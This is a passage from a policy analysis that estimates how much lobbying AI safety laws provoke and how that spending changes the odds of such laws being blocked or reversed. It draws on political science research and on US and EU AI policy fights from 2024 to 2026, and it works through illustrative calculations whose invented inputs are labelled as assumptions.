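Dividing the cost of a joint campaign equally among three laws is only a convention. If the companies would have funded the campaign because of the other two laws alone, the third law added nothing to the spending. Otherwise, it caused all $6 million. A federal campaign also threatens all three laws, so any spending that one state's law adds to it raises the risk for the other two.

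Comparing spending before and after a law passes can also mislead, because lobbying grows even without a new law. Total US lobbying expenditure roughly doubled between 1998 and 2006, according to figures cited in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013). At that rate, a company that spent $10 million would spend $11.9 million two years later. If an AI law passed in between and the company spent $12 million, the law might have caused only $0.1 million of the increase. A better estimate would compare companies that the law covers with similar companies just below its size threshold.

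### How lobbying responds to government activity

*Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* (Leech, Baumgartner, La Pira and colleagues, 2005) used more than 45,000 lobbying reports from 1996 to 2000 to compare the number of reports in each policy area with the number of congressional hearings on it, a measure of government attention. Each additional hearing was associated with about 1.7 more reports from organizations lobbying for themselves and 2.9 more from hired lobbying firms.

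Much of this reflects long-standing differences between policy areas, since some always have many hearings and many lobbyists. When the researchers controlled for earlier lobbying, each additional hearing was associated with only 0.25 more reports from organizations and 1.96 more from hired firms. The estimate for organizations was no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Companies can hire a lobbying firm faster than they can set up a Washington office, so new contracts with outside lobbyists may be the first sign of induced spending.

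These figures do not measure how much spending an enacted law causes, because the reports came from supporters as well as opponents, and lobbying can lead to hearings as well as follow from them. *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2009), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that much lobbying is a response to regulations, not budgets. This makes lobbying in response to AI safety laws more likely, because they regulate companies but involve little public spending.

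Some laws provoke almost no opposition. One of the 98 issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change* was a law on preventing needle injuries in hospitals, which passed both chambers of Congress without an opposing vote, and nobody tried to repeal it. By contrast, after Congress voted to phase out the estate tax, some groups kept lobbying to revisit the decision and others to make it permanent.

Once a law passes, an industry that opposed it also has more work to do, because it must now challenge the status quo instead of defending it. *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) compared the tactics of defenders and challengers on the same 98 issues. Forty-eight percent of challengers drafted legislative language, compared with 23 percent of defenders. Challengers were also more likely to contact members of Congress and to work with legislative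 allies, while defenders could wait until a proposal gained momentum. The comparison covers tactics, not dollars, but it suggests that undoing a law takes an industry more work than blocking a bill. The law's supporters can save their resources for serious attempts at repeal.

### Why one provocation can be costly for years

Few companies lobby, but those that do usually continue. Kerr and colleagues followed 3,260 publicly traded US companies from 1998 to 2006, and only 10 percent lobbied at all during that period. A company that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying in the next. In a typical year, 96 percent of the spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before.

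Kerr and colleagues attribute part of this persistence to the cost of starting to lobby. A company has to find suitable lobbyists, explain its business to them and learn the rules. After that, continuing can be cheaper than stopping and starting again, and lobbying may become more effective as the company builds relationships with officials. A law that leads a company to start lobbying can therefore increase its spending long after the original dispute ends.

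If 92 percent of new lobbyists continued each year, they would lobby for 12.5 years on average (1/0.08). That figure is too high for induced spending, because many of the companies in the data were large enough to lobby anyway. Kerr and colleagues tried to separate the effect of past lobbying from such differences between companies. In one of their models, lobbying in one year raised a company's chance of lobbying the next by 65 percentage points. If a law makes a company start lobbying, its chance of lobbying is then 65 points higher after one year, 42 after two and 27 after three. Including the first year and all later ones, this adds up to about 2.9 years of extra lobbying.

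A second model gives an effect of 44 points, or about 1.8 years, but its method tends to underestimate persistence. Companies can also spend more in later years than in the first. Among those that started lobbying and kept going, median annual spending rose from $74,000 to about $200,000. An estimate that counts only the first year could easily miss more than half of the spending a policy win causes.

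A law causes less additional spending if another law would soon have led the company to start spending anyway. If a second state was going to pass a similar law a year later, the first law may only have made the company start a year earlier.

Kerr and colleagues also studied how companies responded to a policy change that hurt them. In 2004, the annual limit on H-1B visas, which let US companies hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Congress had set the date years earlier, so lobbying in 2004 did not determine the timing. Among 171 large companies with many patents, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6 to 12 percent in one year (from about 10 companies to about 20). The share stayed high for the next two years.

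Every company in this group that lobbied on skilled immigration in 2004 had also lobbied in 2003, but only half had lobbied on that issue. In the sample of 3,260 companies, only Nike took up the issue between 2004 and 2006 without having lobbied on anything in the previous three years. Companies that depended heavily on the visas but had no lobbying operation almost never started one.

The biggest AI companies already lobby, so a safety law is more likely to change what they lobby on than to make them start. Their total spending may therefore barely rise even if they strongly oppose the law. Later, a company can stop fighting the law without spending less, because it keeps its lobbyists and assigns them to something else. In Kerr and colleagues' data, 60 percent of companies that lobbied in two consecutive years changed their set of issues. A company that keeps lobbying is therefore not necessarily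 still opposing the same law, though a team it hired to fight one AI law is available to fight the next.

### How much the other side adds

Extra spending by an industry can also lead its opponents to spend more. On the contested issues in the 98-issue study, the correlation between the two sides' resources was about 0.4. If the industry's resources caused the other side's, and both varied by similar amounts, each extra industry dollar would lead supporters of a rule to spend about 40 cents more. The true response could be smaller, because important issues attract money to both sides even if neither reacts to the other.

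A response of 40 cents would still offset much of the effect of the induced spending. In the earlier example with r at 0.5, the industry doubled its budget and raised the chance of reversal from 5 to 6.9 percent. If both sides start with equal budgets and supporters add 40 cents for each new industry dollar, the chance rises only to 5.9 percent, about half the earlier increase. However, supporters can't then spend that money on another bill.

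In AI politics, Public First launched to counter Leading the Future's influence, Sledge reports. In February 2026, Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million and Public First hoped to raise $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times, or 40 cents for each dollar Leading the Future planned to spend at most. By September, Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. That was 64 cents for each dollar of the $125 million that Leading the Future's donors had provided.

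These ratios may overstate the response, because some people worried about AI would probably have funded political work even without an opponent. The two sums also pay for different things. Half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, which doesn't allow its donations to be spent on elections.

### When money works but the correlation is zero

Spending that responds to a threat can look useless even if it works. For example, an industry that wants to block 200 bills might spend nothing on the 100 weak ones and $5 million on each of the 100 strong ones.

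| | 100 weak bills | 100 strong bills |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked if the industry spends nothing | 80 | 60 |
| Industry spending per bill | $0 | $5 million |
| Blocked with that spending | 80 | 80 |

The industry blocks 80 percent of the bills in each group, so the correlation between spending and success is zero. But its spending blocks 20 bills that would otherwise have passed, at $25 million each. A researcher could detect this effect only by knowing which bills were strong before the industry started spending.

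The opposite error occurs when an industry spends on fights that it expects to win. Suppose it wants to repeal 200 rules, and congressional leaders have scheduled hearings on 100 of them. Congress will repeal 30 of those 100 and 2 of the other 100, whatever the industry does. If the industry spends $2 million on each rule with a hearing and nothing on the rest, its money appears to raise the repeal rate from 2 to 30 percent but has no effect. *Drawing Lobbyists* gives a reason to expect this pattern, since groups don't want to waste effort on a hopeless cause and find it easier to mobilize once the government is paying attention.

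Both errors could affect the evidence on AI laws, in different directions. An industry can save its money for threatening bills, so a simple correlation will tend to understate how much spending helps to block them. It can also wait for a favorable Congress before spending on repeal, which will make that spending look more effective than it is. The real gap between how much spending helps to block bills and how much it helps to repeal laws may therefore be wider than simple correlations suggest.

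Hojnacki and colleagues point out that the 98-issue sample also left out defenders who felt so safe that they never mobilized. Many of them presumably kept the existing policy without spending anything, so including them would have made money look even less useful to defenders.

### What prompted the AI super PACs

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, it planned to target what it saw as unnecessary regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* reports that its advocacy arm wanted a "uniform national approach". Zac Moffatt, one of the group's two leaders, similarly said in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* that its candidates understood the need for a national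 framework. These statements are about state regulation in general rather than a particular law.

The founders also had a model in the crypto industry's Fairshake. Moffatt and his fellow leader, Josh Vlasto, had both held senior roles there, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Gizmodo cites a Wall Street Journal report that Fairshake's success had emboldened the new group. Meta launched its own California super PAC at about the same time, which suggests that separate donors were responding to a shared cause, such as the approaching midterms or the growing number of state AI bills.

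New York's RAISE Act is the law most clearly connected to Leading the Future's spending, because the group spent more than $8 million against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores. But the group launched four months before the governor signed the act in December 2025, so the signing can't have caused the launch, although the act's passage through the legislature that June could have contributed.

Later donations are just as hard to attribute. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the super PAC another $25 million, and it links the industry's spending to a growing patchwork of state rules. The super PAC disclosed the money in April 2026, after the RAISE Act had become law, but the two men had backed the group from the start, and 2026 was an election year.

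The estimates below show how much of the group's known midterm spending of $54 million the RAISE Act caused under different assumptions. They don't use the group's announced budget because it probably includes pledges. Fox News reports that the group raised more than $125 million in 2025, which is far more than it is known to have spent or had left after the midterms.

| Assumption | Spending the act caused |
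|---|---|
| The donors would have copied Fairshake anyway, and the money spent against Bores would have gone to other races | $0 |
| The group was responding equally to ten state laws (an invented number) | $5.4 million |
| The act caused the campaign against Bores and nothing else | $8 million |
| The group would not have existed without the act | $54 million |

The last assumption is implausible, given when the group launched and what its leaders said. The other three are reasonable, so a range of zero to about $8 million is easier to defend than any single figure.

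Public First's spending needs the same adjustment. If Leading the Future would have existed without the RAISE Act, Public First would still have raised most of its money to oppose that group. Only the money raised because of the act should count as a response to the induced spending. Counting all of Public First's money against $8 million or less of induced spending would make the supporters' response look far stronger than it was.

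## What happened to AI rules that industry opposed, 2024 to 2026

The research on spending and policy comes almost entirely from other industries. The AI fights since 2024 provide a small set of cases to compare with it: six prominent state bills, two enacted laws that legislators later weakened or delayed, and several federal attempts to override state rules. Public records rarely show how much anyone spent on a particular fight, so this section mostly compares who won and under what conditions.

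### Six state bills

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train take precautions against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress. The legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how companies used them.

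Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement. Trade groups opposed SB 53 too, though Anthropic endorsed it.

SB 1047 and SB 53 are the closest comparison among these cases because they shared a state, sponsor and governor. The industry was better organized the second time, since Leading the Future and Meta's California super PAC had launched the month before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill still became law, most likely because its requirements were lighter. But Wiener may have written a lighter bill because of the campaign against SB 1047. If so, opponents gained a year's delay and permanently avoided the stricter requirements, which a simple count of one bill blocked and one passed would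 miss.

New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban, cuts the maximum fine to $3 million and closely follows SB 53.

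Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont opposed broader AI bills in 2024 and 2025, and neither got a vote in the state House. On May 1, 2026, the legislature passed SB 5, which includes safeguards for the use of AI in employment and in services for young people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Lamont signed it, although the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it. At about the same time, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a safety law for the most powerful models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its passage among the events that preceded a major federal proposal in June.

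Utah's HB 286 was similar to SB 53, but the White House opposed it in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader on February 12, 2026. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the coming session. If it passes then, the letter will have delayed it by a year. The dispute doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast.

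### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

Colorado is the clearest case of reversal so far. The state's 2024 AI Act covered companies that develop or use AI systems for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and medical care. It would have required them to assess the risk of discrimination, run risk-management programs and make detailed disclosures to the state attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 only after publicly asking legislators to revisit it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026).

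Technology companies, business groups, and some consumer advocates persistently criticized Colorado's AI law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*. In 2025, legislators couldn't agree on how to amend it, but they postponed its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. That fall, Governor Polis convened a working group to draft a new approach.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the US Justice Department filed its own complaint on April 24. On April 27, a federal magistrate judge ordered the state not to enforce the act. xAI and the attorney general had agreed on the order's terms, so it was not a ruling that the act was unconstitutional. xAI would wait to ask for an injunction until the state had finished writing detailed rules under the act or its replacement. In return, the attorney general would not enforce the act until two weeks after the court ruled on that request.

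Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. It removes the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people in advance that an automated system will influence a decision. If the result is unfavorable, they must explain it within 30 days and let the person ask for a human review, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

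The replacement is stricter than the original in a few ways. It has no small-business exemption, and it voids contract terms that protect a company from liability for its own discrimination. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) concludes that the state still regulates AI but with a more targeted model.

The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, eleven months after the original start date. But the state won't enforce it until the attorney general has finished the rules and the courts have resolved the constitutional challenge, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law*. The public will have had no enforceable protection for at least two and a half years after the original law was signed.

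### How much of Colorado's reversal was due to spending

Factors other than opponents' spending after enactment explain much of this history. Polis already wanted changes before he signed the act. He convened the working group months before xAI sued, and legislators adopted the group's framework largely intact, so the lawsuits came too late to shape most of the replacement.

The lawsuits may have affected the timing. Once the attorney general agreed to temporarily stop enforcing the old act, its supporters had less to lose by accepting a new one. But legislators also had to act before June 30 to prevent the old requirements from taking effect, so they might have moved just as quickly without the suits.

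Lobbying could have mattered earlier, by helping to secure the 2025 delay or by influencing the working group. To illustrate with invented numbers, if Polis's reservations already gave the act an 80 percent chance of ending up weaker by mid-2026, and induced lobbying doubled the odds, the chance would rise nine points to 89 percent. With a neutral governor and a baseline of 50 percent, the same lobbying would add 17 points. The outcome in Colorado is consistent with either account, and also with lobbying having had no effect.

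Colorado's reports of lobbying positions could provide better evidence. A researcher could use them to check whether opponents hired more lobbyists after May 2024, and whether the companies that did so got the changes they asked for.

Colorado's act may also be a poor guide to what will happen to laws like SB 53. It affected employers, banks, insurers, landlords and hospitals across the state, so it had many potential opponents with local influence. SB 53 places its main duties on a few very rich companies, which can spend more but are located in fewer legislators' districts.

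### The European Union's delay

The EU also delayed some of the main duties in its AI Act before they began. The rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In July 2025, companies including Airbus and ASML asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, saying the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The amending law, which took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the two start dates to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month.

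Industry therefore got a delay of 16 months for the first group and 12 months for the second, less than the two years it had asked for. The speed fits the earlier evidence from Dür and colleagues that the Commission's proposals usually succeed. Any decisive lobbying probably took place before November 2025. However, the missing standards might have led to a delay even without lobbying.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

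In May 2025, the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version, from Republican Ted Cruz, would have taken funding from states that enforced such laws. Opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Republican Marsha Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium.

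This was a real defeat, since senators can't filibuster this kind of budget bill and a simple majority would have kept the moratorium. But the idea was less unpopular than the margin suggests. The House had already passed the moratorium, and Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost the fight. By September he was saying that the idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*).

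President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and made states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and lawmakers from both parties objected, and that many questioned whether the order was legal. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

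The order's effects have been limited so far. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* describes the Commerce Department's review and two related agency proceedings as stalled. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The statement would not be binding and was still a proposal in late November.

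In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while still letting them regulate how people use the models. Its own requirements included independent audits of the largest developers every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most powerful models, but judged that its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year ban.

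Obernolte and Trahan put the draft's safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. It would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws this clause targets, and gives no expiration date for the prohibition.

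The same preemption bill would also add some protection. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for developers that disobeyed. None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power. An estimate of the protection the public loses through preemption therefore has to subtract the protection the federal law adds.

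On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a revised outline in which the federal rules would be a floor, so states could have stricter ones. Suppose federal law gives companies 15 days to report an incident, one state gives them three days and another gives them 30. Under the July version, federal law could override both states' rules, but under the revised version it would override only the 30-day rule. Courts might still have to decide which of two differently designed laws is more protective, and that would give companies a reason to spend on litigation.

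*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the change and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the text of a revised bill by late November. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal ceiling on state rules and is drafting his own bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

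### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They plan to introduce many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Democratic control makes it harder for industry to get a statute that overrides stricter state laws. Even if all 44 Republican senators backed it, they would need 16 Democrats to end a filibuster, and Democratic leaders would have to allow a vote.

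Passing a strict federal law will be difficult too. If every Democrat voted for it, supporters would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the administration prefers light regulation and could veto any bill. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. None of the three speakers on a December panel, who included Fiefia and CCIA's chief executive, predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

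The president's position could change, however. Bullock writes that administration officials who had dismissed concerns about AI's security risks began to take them seriously after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Voters may push in the same direction. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on how they voted, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

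### The cases in one table

In the first six rows, the status quo was having no such rule, and in the others it was an enacted law or a group of state laws.

| Fight | Who defended the status quo | What the rule's opponents did | Executive's position | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | AI companies and investors | Lobbied legislators and the governor | Governor opposed the bill | Blocked by veto in 2024 |
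| Utah HB 286 | White House | Wrote to the state Senate's leader | White House opposed the bill | Sponsor withdrew it |
| California SB 53 | Trade groups | Lobbied against the bill | Governor signed | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | Trade groups | Sought a veto or changes | Governor wanted changes | Law, with weaker duties |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Trade groups | Testified and sought a veto | Governor signed | Law |
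| Illinois SB 315 | Companies that preferred a national standard | Lobbied Congress to preempt state laws | Governor did not block it | Law |
| Colorado AI Act | Supporters of the 2024 act | Lobbied and sued | Governor and Justice Department wanted change | Delayed, then replaced |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Supporters of the original dates | Asked for a two-year pause | Commission proposed a delay | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |
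| Ten-year moratorium | State officials and consumer groups | Sought preemption in a budget bill | White House supported it | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order and FTC statement | State officials and privacy groups | Welcomed the order | President issued the order | No court ruling against a state AI law |
| FRONTIER Act | State legislators | Sought a single national standard | White House wants a national standard | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |

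### Which patterns fit the research

Congress has neither overridden state AI laws nor passed a major safety law of its own. In the states, four of the six bills became law. Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York, Connecticut, Illinois and Colorado, so each state had close to a single veto player in Tsebelis's sense. Colorado's legislature replaced its own law within two years. These outcomes fit the prediction that such states can both enact and undo rules more easily than Congress.

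The outcomes also fit the large effect of the administration's position in the 98-issue study, but some of that agreement is automatic. Five of the six state bills reached a governor, and a governor's signature makes a bill law. A governor's position can also result from lobbying, as Newsom's veto of SB 1047 may have. The White House's record is more informative because it had no formal vote in either of its clearest tests. It stopped Utah's HB 286 with a letter, but there it was defending the status quo and one Senate leader could keep the bill from a vote. It couldn't save the moratorium, which would have changed existing policy and needed a majority in Congress. Executive support may therefore be more effective when it favors existing policy.

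Weakening has been more common than repeal. Colorado replaced its act, the EU postponed some duties, New York cut back a bill before it took effect, and California's second bill asked for less than its first. None of these governments simply abolished an AI law. (Colorado's new statute formally "repeals and reenacts" the old one, so a researcher who searched for the word "repeal" would count it as one.)

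Research finds that existing policy is protected against change, but this protection seems weaker for laws that do not yet apply. Colorado and the EU both changed their rules before the duties in question took effect. At that stage, companies have not yet paid to comply, and nobody has benefited from the law in practice. SB 53, in force since January 2026, has so far survived. Two cases suggest this pattern but do not confirm it. If it is real, spending between a law's enactment and its start date threatens the law more than the same spending later.

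Preemption proposals have narrowed even as AI companies increased their lobbying and funded super PACs. The 2025 moratorium covered most state AI laws, the June 2026 draft covered rules on building models, the July bill covered three kinds of safety rule, and Trahan's November outline would let states keep stricter versions of even those rules. Alarming new models, public opinion and the midterms all pushed towards stricter rules, and preemption might have lost ground faster without the spending, so this trend doesn't show that the spending backfired. Broadband Breakfast quotes Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, on another obstacle: "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption." Each new state law adds to the state policy that Congress would have to displace.

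AI companies also disagreed with each other about safety rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while trade groups opposed it. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation with mandatory risk assessments and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Adding Anthropic's budget to xAI's to measure opposition to safety rules would therefore overstate that opposition and miss some of the money supporting the rules.

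### Why these cases can't give a rate

Opponents blocked two of the six state bills. The six are not a random sample, because bills that pass or provoke a public fight attract attention, while most others fail with little notice. Even with a random sample of six, the true blocking rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. About 12 percent of those bills became law, compared with two thirds of the six here. But 12 percent isn't the right baseline for bills that industry opposed, since many of the other bills failed without any industry opposition.

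The reversal rate is zero, 33 or 50 percent, depending on what counts as a reversal. Of the six enacted laws in the table (SB 53, RAISE, SB 5, SB 315, Colorado's act and the EU's), none has been eliminated without a replacement. Legislators have weakened or delayed two since enactment, or 33 percent. Including New York's amendments to RAISE, which legislators passed after Hochul had signed the original text, brings the total to three, or 50 percent.

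These laws are also too new for a count made now to show how many will survive five or ten years. The oldest two date from 2024, and the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027. The cases aren't independent either. New York modeled its final text on California's, and one federal statute could override several state laws at once, so three surviving laws could become three reversals with the same cause.

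A useful dataset would start with every AI bill introduced in a given year, before anyone knew which would pass. Researchers would record the governor's initial position on each bill and the lobbying on both sides, then follow the bill for several years and note any changes to its text or start date. They could then compare bills that had similar prospects but attracted different amounts of opposition spending.

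## Working the conversion with numbers

Converting spending into a probability takes a few lines of arithmetic, but choosing the inputs is hard. Anyone making an estimate should label which inputs come from data and which are guesses.

### The procedure

1. Choose a route by which opponents could undo the rule, such as repeal by the state legislature, and a period, such as two years.
2. Set the baseline probability for that route and period, and convert it to odds.
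3. Estimate what opponents would spend on that route without and with the induced spending. Do the same for supporters, including any money they raise in response.
4. Turn the change in spending into an odds multiplier, M. In the contest function, divide the factor by which opponents' spending grows by the factor by which supporters' spending grows, then raise the result to the power r.
5. Multiply the baseline odds by M, which is the same as adding ln M to the log-odds. Convert the new odds back to a probability.
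6. Repeat this for every other route and combine the results. A rule survives only if it survives every route, so with three routes the chance of reversal is 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)(1 − p_C). The added risk is this figure with the induced spending minus the same figure without it.

The same steps work for blocking, with the chance that a bill fails in place of the chance that a law is reversed.

### An invented state law

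Suppose a state requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's supporters want to know how much the spending provoked by the law will raise the chance of its reversal within two years. The state has no initiative or veto referendum, so opponents have three routes to reversing the law. Every number in this table is an assumption.

| Assumed input | State legislature | Federal preemption | Court ruling |
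|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Opponents' spending without the induced part | $4 million | $40 million | $2 million |
| Opponents' spending with it | $8 million | $44 million | $4 million |
| Supporters' spending before they respond | $4 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Supporters' spending after they respond | $5.6 million | $21.6 million | $2 million |
| r | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

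The law provokes $10 million of new opposition spending in total. Supporters add 40 cents for each new dollar opponents spend on the legislature and Congress, but the state's legal budget stays the same. The lower r for courts reflects a guess that judges respond less to money than legislators do.

In the legislature, opponents' spending doubles while supporters' spending grows by a factor of 1.4. The ratio of opponents' to supporters' spending therefore grows by a factor of 1.43, and its square root, M, is 1.20. The odds of reversal rise from 0.0526 to 0.0629, which raises the probability from 5 to 5.9 percent. The same steps raise the chance of preemption from 6 to 6.05 percent and the chance of a court ruling against the law from 4 to 4.6 percent.

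Without the induced spending, the law's chance of surviving all three routes is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.8573, so the chance of reversal is 14.27 percent. With the spending, the chance of reversal is 15.65 percent. The $10 million therefore raises the chance of reversal by about 1.4 percentage points.

Most of that comes from the legislature, because adding $4 million doubles opponents' budget there but increases their large budget for the preemption campaign only slightly.

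The added risk depends heavily on r. It is 5.1 points if r is 1 in every route, 0.4 points if r is 0.1, and 0.04 points if r is 0.01, which is roughly the value that Kang's estimates imply for a large opposition budget. The added risk also depends on the baseline. If the governor already had doubts about the law and the chance of reversal in the legislature were 20 percent instead of 5, the same spending there would add 3 points instead of 0.9.

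Combining the routes this way assumes they are independent, but they probably aren't, since a president who dislikes state AI laws may support both preemption and a lawsuit. Reversals by different routes would then tend to happen together, and the total chance of reversal would be lower than the formula implies.

### Odds multipliers from the 98-issue study

An analyst can take M from the models in *Lobbying and Policy Change* instead of assuming r. Moving challengers from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resource advantage raised their chance of success within two years from 17 to 32 percent. The odds rise from 0.205 to 0.471, so M is about 2.3. If a law has a 5 percent chance of repeal within two years, the same move would raise that chance to 10.8 percent.

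For defenders of existing policy, the chance rose from 76 to 94 percent, an M of about 4.9. This figure applies to an industry trying to block a new bill. If the industry had an even chance of blocking the bill, the move would raise that chance to 83 percent.

The standard errors of the coefficients give a range for each multiplier. For challengers, the multiplier M is 2.3, and its natural logarithm is 0.83. Dividing 0.83 by the two-year coefficient of 0.72 gives the size of the move, about 1.16 units on the study's resource scale. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.31, so its 95 percent range is 0.72 ± 1.96 × 0.31, or 0.11 to 1.33. Multiplying both ends by 1.16 and converting back from logarithms gives a range for M of about 1.1 to 4.6.

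| Model | M (95 percent range) | Assumed baseline | Probability after the move (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challengers, two years | 2.3 (1.1 to 4.6) | 5% | 10.8% (5.7% to 19.6%) |
| Challengers, four years | 1.07 (0.65 to 1.8) | 9.75% | 10.4% (6.6% to 16.0%) |
| Defenders, two years | 4.9 (1.4 to 17.5) | 50% | 83% (58% to 95%) |

The four-year baseline is the chance of repeal in either of two periods that each carry a 5 percent risk (1 − 0.95²). The central estimates for challengers imply that a law has a 10.8 percent chance of repeal within two years but only a 10.4 percent chance within four, which is impossible because a law repealed within two years has also been repealed within four. This contradiction is unsurprising given how much the ranges overlap, but it is a good reason not to rely on either central estimate.

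Using these multipliers for an AI law also assumes that resources multiply the odds by the same amount in all circumstances. Baumgartner and colleagues themselves doubt this, writing that "simple additive models of policy change are likely always to come up short", because policymakers watch one another and tend to move together. Extra spending might then have no effect in most years but a large effect in a year when a scandal or an election has already put a law in danger.

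### From a resource scale to dollars

The weakest step is deciding how far a given amount of spending moves an industry along the resource scale, which isn't measured in dollars. The scale averages ten standardized measures, so raising one of them by a standard deviation raises the average by 0.1.

If induced spending raised only the industry's lobbying expenditure by one standard deviation, challengers' log-odds would rise by 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072. M would then be 1.07, and a 5 percent chance of repeal would become 5.4 percent.

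Money can also pay for in-house lobbyists, outside firms, former officials and campaign contributions. If it raised all five measures by one standard deviation each, M would be 1.43 and the chance would be 7.0 percent. The other side's resources reduce this advantage, so if supporters of the rules offset 40 percent of the increase, the chance would be 6.1 percent.

To move the full 1.16 units, the industry would have to raise all ten measures by more than a standard deviation, including those that a lobbying budget can't buy. The 10.8 percent figure is therefore closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of the effect of induced spending.

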